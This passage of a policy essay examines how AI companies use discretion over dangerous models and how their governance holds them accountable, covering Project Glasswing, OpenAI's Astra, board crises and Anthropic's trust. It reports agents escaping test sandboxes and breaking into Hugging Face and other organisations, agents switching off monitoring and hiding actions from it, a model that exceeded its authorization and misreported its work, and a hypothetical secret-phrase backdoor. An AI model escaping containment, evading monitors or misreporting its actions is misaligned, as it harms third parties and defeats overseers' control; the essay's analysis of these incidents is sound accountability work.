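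If a company can refuse a government the use of its technology, a use goes ahead only when both agree, so nobody has to decide which of them is more trustworthy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government wants to use a model in 100 ways, ten of them abusive. The company refuses six of the abusive uses and mistakenly refuses nine of the 90 legitimate ones. If it is the only supplier, four abuses go ahead instead of ten, but the government also loses nine legitimate uses.

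If rivals take on 80% of whatever a company refuses, about nine of the ten abuses happen anyway, and the government loses only about two legitimate uses. Competition therefore makes a refusal less of a threat to elected government, but also less useful to the public. Its remaining effect is mostly publicity. Many Americans learned from this dispute what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, which they would not have learned if the company had quietly signed.

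Refusal is a difficult case when the company is the sole supplier, because it amounts to a veto. The country would depend on the company's executives to judge which nine legitimate uses to lose. The result would be similar if all the frontier companies adopted the same restriction, even though each was only declining to sell its own product.

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders think it is a mistake to rely on either side. They describe the original disagreement as ordinary bargaining. In their view, the Pentagon may demand products that meet its needs, companies may decide whether to provide them, and only the government's "vindictive threats" were out of place. They admire Amodei's stand but call it "primarily posturing", since Anthropic had willingly taken military money and a reputation for ethics attracts customers. The evidence on whether the stand helped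 Anthropic commercially is mixed. The company has told the courts that the blacklisting threatened billions of dollars in revenue, but its value rose enormously in the same months.

Their solution is legislation, which doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. If the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, Congress should restrict them and protect companies from retaliation when they decline government work. Unlike a term in one company's contract, a statute would bind every supplier and outlast any chief executive. But Congress has to pass it, and the president who would have to sign it may not want the restriction. A company's refusal is a poor substitute for such a law, but it doesn't prevent Congress from passing one.

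### From declining to switching off

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three kinds of power as a single veto. A company can refuse to supply a technology, supply it on conditions, or supply it and keep the ability to change it or turn it off after people depend on it. The third is by far the most dangerous and the most open to the charge of domination, because by then the user has usually given up the alternatives, like the hospital that let its specialists go.

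| Case | What the company could do | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer to leave the Pentagon's systems | Stop supplying Claude after a handover | Declining |
| Starlink near Crimea, on Isaacson's corrected account | Leave coverage off where it was already off | Declining, but with a limit the user didn't know about |
| Anthropic's two exceptions | Object, or sue, if the Pentagon broke the contract | Attaching terms |
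| Refusals trained into Claude | Limit the model before delivery, when the buyer can test it | Terms built into the product |
| Exceptions by telephone, on Michael's account | Permit or forbid a use in real time | Continuing control over permission |
| Starlink around Kherson, on Reuters's account | Cut off troops who were using it | Continuing control over the system |
| The McBombalds bomb | Disarm it near cities by a built-in switch | Terms built into the product, plus a private arsenal |

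Under its 2023 contract with the Pentagon, SpaceX formally gave up control of some terminals but still operated the satellites. The Pentagon could sue if the company broke the agreement, but a lawsuit wouldn't restore a connection during a battle.

The distinction helps to explain why the two judges saw Anthropic differently. Lin looked at what the company could do after delivery, which was nothing, and saw a supplier with unwelcome terms, while Katsas focused on training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By that reasoning, nearly every software supplier has continuing control, because nearly all write the next version. It matters more who decides whether to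 install that version, and Lin found that the Pentagon does.

Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao had a reasonable worry about terms built into a model. A buyer can't read a model the way it can read a contract, and its tests may miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. The worry is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, but not to prefer a supplier that has stated no restrictions, since a company that meant to sabotage a model would be unlikely to announce its objections first.

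How much trust a company needs depends on which of these powers it holds. A government doesn't need to trust a company that openly declines to supply something others also sell. But if a company can switch off a system during a battle, only its good character protects the people using it. Ukraine's soldiers could not assess Musk's character or appeal his decision.

The Pentagon is better protected from Anthropic's decisions than most of the company's other customers are. It has models that Anthropic can't alter or monitor, it runs its own tests, and it decides when to install a replacement. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that let Anthropic detect uses it considers harmful and sometimes intervene in real time. A hospital that relies on that version is much more exposed to the company's decisions than the Pentagon is, and has far less power to bargain over them.

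## How have AI companies used their discretion over dangerous models?

A company that has trained a dangerous model decides who may use it before any hospital or army can depend on it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each decided who could use a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Both had wide discretion and said they used it for safety, so their record is a fair test of premise 2, that a trustworthy actor will use its power well.

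### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not yet sell to the public. The model had found thousands of software flaws that the developers didn't know about, and attackers could use the same ability to break into systems. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic thought the model might make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The company therefore limited access to selected organisations, which would use the model to find and repair flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing.

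Anthropic chose which organisations got access. Its *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, but described them only as ones that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure".

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, and gave a clearer criterion for choosing them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Neither announcement describes how an organisation could appeal a rejection or learn the reason for it.

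There was a good case for this caution. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers would have received it on the same day as defenders, who need time to repair software. Willison (2026) relays the company's view that the whole industry needed time to prepare. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Many organisations that never got access also benefit, because a repair to Linux protects everyone who installs it. Outside testing also supported Anthropic's concern. The British government's AI Security Institute found the model a significant step up from earlier ones, though it couldn't tell whether the model could defeat well-defended systems.

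The complaint is that a private firm was choosing whose systems to defend first. Suppose a regional hospital keeps its patient records on old software that nobody else uses. An attack could kill its patients but would affect far fewer than 100 million people, so the hospital would rank low on Anthropic's list, and it would gain nothing from repairs to other people's software. It would be in much the same position as the hospital the stroke firm rejects. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. By June, about 200 organisations had access, which is at most one in a thousand of those Anthropic thought would need it.

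Access was also commercially valuable. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the named partners, sell security products and could gain an advantage over rivals that Anthropic hadn't chosen. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. These companies run much of the world's software and would appear on any sensible list, so their inclusion isn't evidence of favouritism. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic chose them for the software they run or for their business ties, just as outsiders couldn't tell whether J. P. Morgan's emergency loans in 1907 went to the soundest firms or the ones he knew.

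Banks outside America had a more specific grievance about unequal access. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported on 21 April that several American banks already had the model while the rest of the industry was trying to catch up. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have it, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. He had influence and could complain publicly, but he couldn't make Anthropic answer him. The company did agree to admit British banks, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks*.

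### What governments knew and could do

How much a government learned about Mythos Preview depended largely on its relationship with Anthropic. The company worked with the American government on expanding the programme, and the British institute tested the model, but most of Europe knew much less. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports on a POLITICO survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and even it hadn't been able to test the model. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told POLITICO he found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks.

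Europe was partly at fault. The Decoder reports that Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, while the EU's AI Office was struggling to hire people. It is hard for a company to consult a regulator that lacks the staff to understand what it is told. But the EU may also have lost legal power because Anthropic, out of caution, kept the model off the market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, argued that the company would have faced binding obligations if it had put the model on the market. EU guidelines treat some internal uses as a market release, so her reading may not be definitive. If she is right, withholding a dangerous model protects the public from attackers but also keeps the model away from the regulator.

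The American government has shown that it can overrule Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reports that on 12 June the company disabled some access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with an export-control directive. About two weeks later the government reportedly let it restore some access to Mythos 5 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access*, 2026).

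The US directive was an external check, but it didn't help the Europeans. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that early testers such as Cisco kept the preview version while the EU's own cybersecurity agency lost access. European defenders now depended on a company and a foreign government, neither of which was accountable to them, so state control was no fairer to them than the company's.

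### How OpenAI limited Astra

OpenAI made a similar decision about its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as its staff had concluded the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote this definition, decided that Astra met it, and then judged its safeguards good enough for release.

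OpenAI planned to give the public a restricted version of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. A programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue would follow. OpenAI published less about its choice than Anthropic had. *Path to Astra* doesn't name the testers or give criteria for choosing them, and it doesn't mention a way to appeal or any consultation with governments.

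OpenAI also had good reason to be cautious. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for the previous model. It failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, though other safeguards might have caught some of those. The company acknowledged that its checks would sometimes block legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI also had money at stake. Fortune (2026) reports that it sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. A company that sells the best defence and decides who may have it will be tempted to put large customers first, and unless outsiders know its criteria for access, they can't check whether it does. By November OpenAI had also opened a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to customers of another programme, Daybreak Red, according to The Vanguard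 USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

### Accidents in the companies' own tests

These access programmes were mainly meant to stop outsiders from misusing a model, but the most serious failures that became public in 2026 happened inside the companies, while they were testing or training models.

In July OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long series of actions without step-by-step instructions, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents allegedly took part. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators traced some 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. They believe the agents were looking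 for material connected with the test, and they found that the only customer content the agents had read was five datasets.

The damage was therefore modest, but OpenAI can take little credit for that. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company in November, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

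Anthropic had similar accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests went back to April, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to protect other people's software. Meta has also revealed that a model reached real organisations during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

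In another incident, OpenAI's agents gained access on 18 June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, so it waited at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks. It may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened, but officials can't close a gap in a health portal or warn patients about it until they know it exists.

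### How outsiders found out

| Event | When it happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws | By April | Anthropic announced it on 7 April |
| Breaches in Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |
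| Attack on Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July |
| Astra's possible critical abilities | Early August | OpenAI announced them on 7 August |
| Escape from an OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI disclosed it within days |
| More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI | During testing | OpenAI told California's investigators, and the state published the number on 16 November |

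The companies announced dangerous abilities promptly but were often slow to report accidents. This may be partly because announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it, while reporting an accident only embarrasses the company. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* found that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

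OpenAI did sometimes disclose unflattering information about its models. On 20 July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because it had failed in new ways that earlier tests had missed. In early October, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

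The 80 losses of control are harder to interpret. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made 27 of them public by the time California sued. The rest may be minor, since the total is OpenAI's own count and includes cases in which nobody was attacked. But on 16 September the company had promised to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". Unless that promise covers only new incidents, being minor doesn't explain why an incident wasn't disclosed.

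California also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and told the organisations affected. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Pauses and a withheld release

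OpenAI also limited its own training several times. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the attack and early results from Astra as the reasons. On 20 September another research model got past the network restrictions, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). It restarted on 1 October, after blocking internet access during training, but didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

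In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the next day, presents the pauses and the withheld model as examples of deliberate pacing.

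Self-restraint, like any sign of trustworthiness, is weak evidence if untrustworthy companies would show it too. After a public disaster, even a cynical company might pause for two weeks to calm regulators and repair its own systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of trustworthy companies and 70% of untrustworthy ones would do so. Someone who was 86% confident that a company was trustworthy should then be about 89% confident after seeing it pause. But if 50% of trustworthy companies and only 10% of untrustworthy ones would accept a costly delay that nobody had demanded, seeing one should raise that person's confidence from 86% to about 97%.

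OpenAI's two training pauses mostly resemble the first example, because each followed an incident. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had used the model. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, since customers dislike software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

Anthropic's clearest use of its discretion is a six-week delay in starting to train new frontier models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, the company said it decided on the delay independently of any security incidents. If so, the delay is unusually good evidence of its intentions, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the reason. The company had also dropped its earlier pledge to pause, so nobody could count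 on it to delay again.

### Character, competence or competition?

OpenAI's staff are good at building powerful models, but their record at containing them is poor. California alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, they ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. On 1 September the company published tests in which Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, whereas its predecessor had done so 56% of the time. Less than three weeks later, a different model escaped during training. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but according to the complaint, the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

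O'Neill advises judging competence in specific matters. By that standard, someone could have been right to trust OpenAI to understand its models better than any regulator, but wrong to trust it to run a dangerous test. The company does seem to be learning, since it now says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, an ability that would have mattered a great deal on 20 September.

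The evidence about OpenAI's character is mixed. It called its own failure a "warning shot" and told more than 100 organisations that its agents had been involved in unauthorised activity, which a thoroughly dishonest company would be unlikely to do. But if California's account is right, OpenAI was more willing to publish reports it had written or commissioned than to answer questions it hadn't chosen. In Bovens' terms, it would then have shown some accountability as a virtue while resisting accountability as a mechanism.

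OpenAI's main defence is that other companies have the same problem. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesman says the lawsuit singled the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's character, but it weakens the case for relying on a company's trustworthiness. Anthropic has a reputation for being more careful than its rivals, and its tests still breached three organisations. If every leading company has such accidents, putting the most trustworthy one in charge helps less than people might hope.

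Competition could explain why the same thing happened at several companies. Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in the Indian Express, say it keeps even careful companies in the race. They discuss Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after working at both companies and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture at OpenAI that values growth above safety, a claim about both competition and character.

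But perhaps nobody yet knows how to contain agents this capable, in which case a company with no rivals would have accidents too. If companies are careless because they are in a hurry, a rule that slowed all of them would help directly, whereas if containment is too difficult, slowing down would only give them time to work out how to do it. Neither explanation requires anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic to be a bad person, and the events of 2026 can't show which is right, because every company involved was both in a hurry and doing something new.

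### What outsiders had to take on trust

Hugging Face discovered the attack because its staff were skilled enough to notice it. An organisation with weaker security might never have known, so the incidents that victims detect are probably a biased sample. To learn about the rest, the public relies on companies to look for their own failures and report them.

Outsiders also depended on the companies to tell them most of the good news. If Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos Preview and shared it with a few favoured customers, other defenders wouldn't have known what was coming. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had really stopped training in September, and they didn't learn that it had restarted until three weeks later.

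Outsiders can learn more if the company lets them in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and reported several new weaknesses on 22 October. An agent could have used one of them to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

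OpenAI now proposes common standards that would require a company to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. It says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its models' scores to help establish the measure, but InfoCom reports that the scores come from the company's internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

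## Do the companies' own internal checks make them accountable?

OpenAI's executives formally answer to a non-profit with a safety committee, and Anthropic's to a board with a majority chosen by an independent trust. If these arrangements work, the companies have less discretion over dangerous models than they seem to. Like any accountability forum, one inside a company must be able to question executives, judge them and impose consequences, but it must also be able to survive their opposition. An ethics committee that a hospital director can dissolve when it rules against her is only advisory, even if she has followed its rulings for years.

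### The board that fired Sam Altman

In June 2023 an interviewer at a Bloomberg conference asked Sam Altman why people should trust him. He said they shouldn't, because no one person should be trusted with this technology. He pointed out that he had no special voting shares and that the board could fire him, which he thought was important. This answer was better than an appeal to his character because it pointed to a check on him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that Altman had helped design a structure in which OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

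OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that evening. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and its supplier of computing power, heard the news only shortly before the public did.

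On Saturday investors and senior staff began pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday he went back to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only one of the four to keep a seat.

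The directors had every legal power they needed, but Microsoft and the staff had more leverage. If the employees had left, the board would have controlled a company with nobody to build or run its models. Many employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote on the board, but together they reversed its decision in four days.

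The board was also poorly informed. It relied on the chief executive for most of what it knew, so its complaint that he wasn't candid was partly a complaint that it couldn't do its job. Toner later said the directors had found out on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released.

In the revolt's defence, the staff could say that they were holding an unaccountable board to account, because the directors had dismissed a popular leader without properly explaining why. They may also have been right about Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not concerns about AI safety. But the board was meant to protect OpenAI's mission from financial pressure, and it could not withstand that pressure even when it was sure enough of its judgement to fire Altman. A future board with a stronger case would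 face the same threat of resignations.

### What two attorneys general required

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, had to accept the change because both supervise charities.

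The two officials set conditions. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's agreement with California lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. It also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's terms also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' gains, on questions of safety and security.

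On paper, the committee passes more of the test than the 2023 board did. OpenAI set it up by its own decision and could at first have abolished it the same way. The committee is still an internal body, but OpenAI can no longer remove its powers alone. Ignoring or weakening it would now break an agreement with a public official who has power over charities and who has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

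It is harder to tell whether the committee uses its powers. Under OpenAI's ordinary procedure, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone acting for him, decides whether to release the model. The committee therefore has to notice a problem and intervene. If it never halts a release, an outsider cannot tell whether that is because Altman always decides well or because the committee never objects. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed "because they're not required to make very much public".

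Aprill also points out that many of the foundation's directors sit on the commercial company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". When these directors supervise the company for the foundation, they are supervising themselves. Brandeis made the same complaint about bankers who sat on both sides of a deal. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined it in September 2026, although he attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, so the companies seem to choose their overseers from a fairly small group.

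### A lawsuit that came too late

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises in court. He had given the organisation about $38 million in its early years, and he claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

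A court is well equipped for this because it can make people produce documents and answer questions under oath, and a company can't dissolve it. Musk's case against OpenAI had already made the founders' 2017 emails public. But in May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* explains that the jury thought he knew, or should have known, about the shift towards profit years before he sued in 2024. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal.

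So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its promises to the public. Musk is right that the verdict doesn't clear the company, but it doesn't support his accusation either. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk had founded xAI by the time he sued, so a victory would have benefited his own business. That motive doesn't make his claim false, but a charity's promises are not well protected if enforcing them depends on a former donor who waits until he has a rival company. Attorneys general can act without such a motive, which makes the conditions they obtained in 2025 more useful to the public than Musk's lawsuit has been.

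### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its chief lawyer, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he said it couldn't. That was good news for investors but less clearly good for the public, because a chief executive who is safe from sudden dismissal is also harder to stop.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns one share of a special class of stock (Class T) and uses it to elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have experience in areas such as AI safety and national security, and rules meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company. The founders helped choose the first trustees, but trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither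 Amodei nor the shareholders can fill the trust with allies through an ordinary vote.

The trust may elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it cannot dismiss Amodei, the chief executive. A spokesperson confirmed this in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported the same from the company's share prospectus in 2026. However, a board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust could keep replacing its four directors until they agreed to do so. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's happening at Anthropic.

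This route would be too slow to stop a dangerous release. The trustees would have to learn of the danger, replace directors who disagreed with them and wait for the new ones to overrule management, while a release can take an afternoon. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen nothing in the prospectus that clearly requires management to leave such a decision to the board.

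A vacancy can weaken the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October as having three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders, and an empty seat that belonged to the trust. Amodei, the chief executive, had the casting vote in a tie, so while the seat stayed empty, the trust's three directors could not outvote him and the other two shareholder-elected directors, even if they all agreed.

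The trustees cannot hold a financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can. One of these directors is Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic's shares when the company listed. This conflict of interest is mild because any gain would go to charity rather than to him, but a fall in the share price would still hurt causes he cares about.

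### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Earlier reports said its seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes through special shares. The prospectus broadly confirms this, but there is only one special share, held by a company called Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, but no vote on the other four. The founders vote among themselves on how to use the share, so any four of them can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

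The founders' ordinary shares give each of them another 1.6% of the vote, according to Financial Express. If all seven vote together, they have about 61% (50.1% plus seven times 1.6%). UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the special share's voting power doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own and won't shrink when the company issues new shares.

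| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Who becomes a trustee | The existing trustees |
| Four of the seven directors | The trust |
| The other three directors | Shareholders, with the founders holding a majority of the votes |
| Whether the chief executive keeps his job | The board |
| Whether to change the trust without its consent | A large enough majority of shareholders, under the 2023 terms |

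The last row describes the trust's main weakness. Lawyers who helped design the trust explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' agreement. They call this a failsafe against the trustees and say that the required majority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from before the listing, objects that outsiders can't judge the trust's strength without knowing how large the majority must be. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is private.

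The founders' new votes could make the trust either safer or weaker. If their special share counts towards the supermajority, outside investors could not override the trust without the founders, which would protect it against a revolt by shareholders who wanted faster growth. But the trust is supposed to restrain the founders too, and they would start with 61% of the votes for any change they wanted. How well it could restrain them would depend heavily on the threshold. At two-thirds they would need roughly another 6% of the votes, while at 90% they would need most of the other investors.

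According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company's reason for giving the founders this control is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This comes close to an argument from trustworthiness, which Anthropic doesn't usually make. The company is addressing investors rather than regulators. Secure control protects the founders whether they delay a profitable model or release a dangerous one. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors.

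The trust also relies on character. Frazier calls the selection of five people to oversee such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". With wise and stubborn trustees, Anthropic may be one of the better-supervised companies in the industry, but if they are passive, only shareholders can override them, and the people a dangerous model would harm have no say. In February 2026, the trust didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the company's reasons, but they didn't have to explain themselves to anyone who had relied on the pledge.

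### A rule inside the product

Anthropic has also tried to build a check into Claude itself. Claude's constitution, which the company uses in training, says that Claude should refuse to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. People trying to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and have sometimes failed because too many refused. If AI could do the work of all these people, that obstacle would disappear, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as some of them would have.

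The constitution suggests judging whether power is legitimate by how someone gained it, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether its holder acts openly. Anthropic's own power meets this standard only moderately well. The company gained that power lawfully and publishes a good deal about its models, but few outside bodies can overrule what it does with them.

Anthropic can rewrite the rule, so Hobbes' remark about people bound only to themselves applies here too. But changing a published text doesn't change a model the company has already trained. Suppose an executive wanted Claude to help rig an election next week. If the training had worked, the existing model would refuse. He would have to persuade engineers to train a different model or remove the safeguard, which would take time and create witnesses, some of whom might refuse or warn the public. The rule would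 be much less useful if the company's leaders all agreed on the plan and had months to prepare.

Under the constitution, Claude should also not resist when Anthropic legitimately tries to correct or retrain it. There is a good reason for this, since a model with mistaken values would be far more dangerous if it resisted its developers. But it means that Claude may refuse to take part in a seizure of power and may not sabotage the training that would make the next version more willing. Claude's only check on Anthropic is therefore refusal, which depends on the company's continued consent. Claude also sees only what users and developers show it, so someone could hide a plot by dividing it into a hundred tasks that each looked like ordinary office work.

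Outsiders can verify some of this. Anyone can read the constitution and test whether the public version of Claude refuses to help with a coup. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, and the company has others for special purposes. A test of the public model gives little evidence about a model that only Anthropic's staff can use. Tests could also miss a hidden exception, because a developer could train a model to obey anyone who typed a secret phrase, and testers who didn't know the phrase would see only refusals. Nobody has shown that Claude contains such an exception, but its refusals in public tests can't rule one out.

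### Borrowing the forms of public life

Anthropic has a constitution, OpenAI has a safety committee, and Meta has an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court would. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that copying public institutions in this way can make a company's decisions less arbitrary and teach it to give reasons. This may justify how the company makes its decisions, but it doesn't justify the company's power to make them, because "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship".

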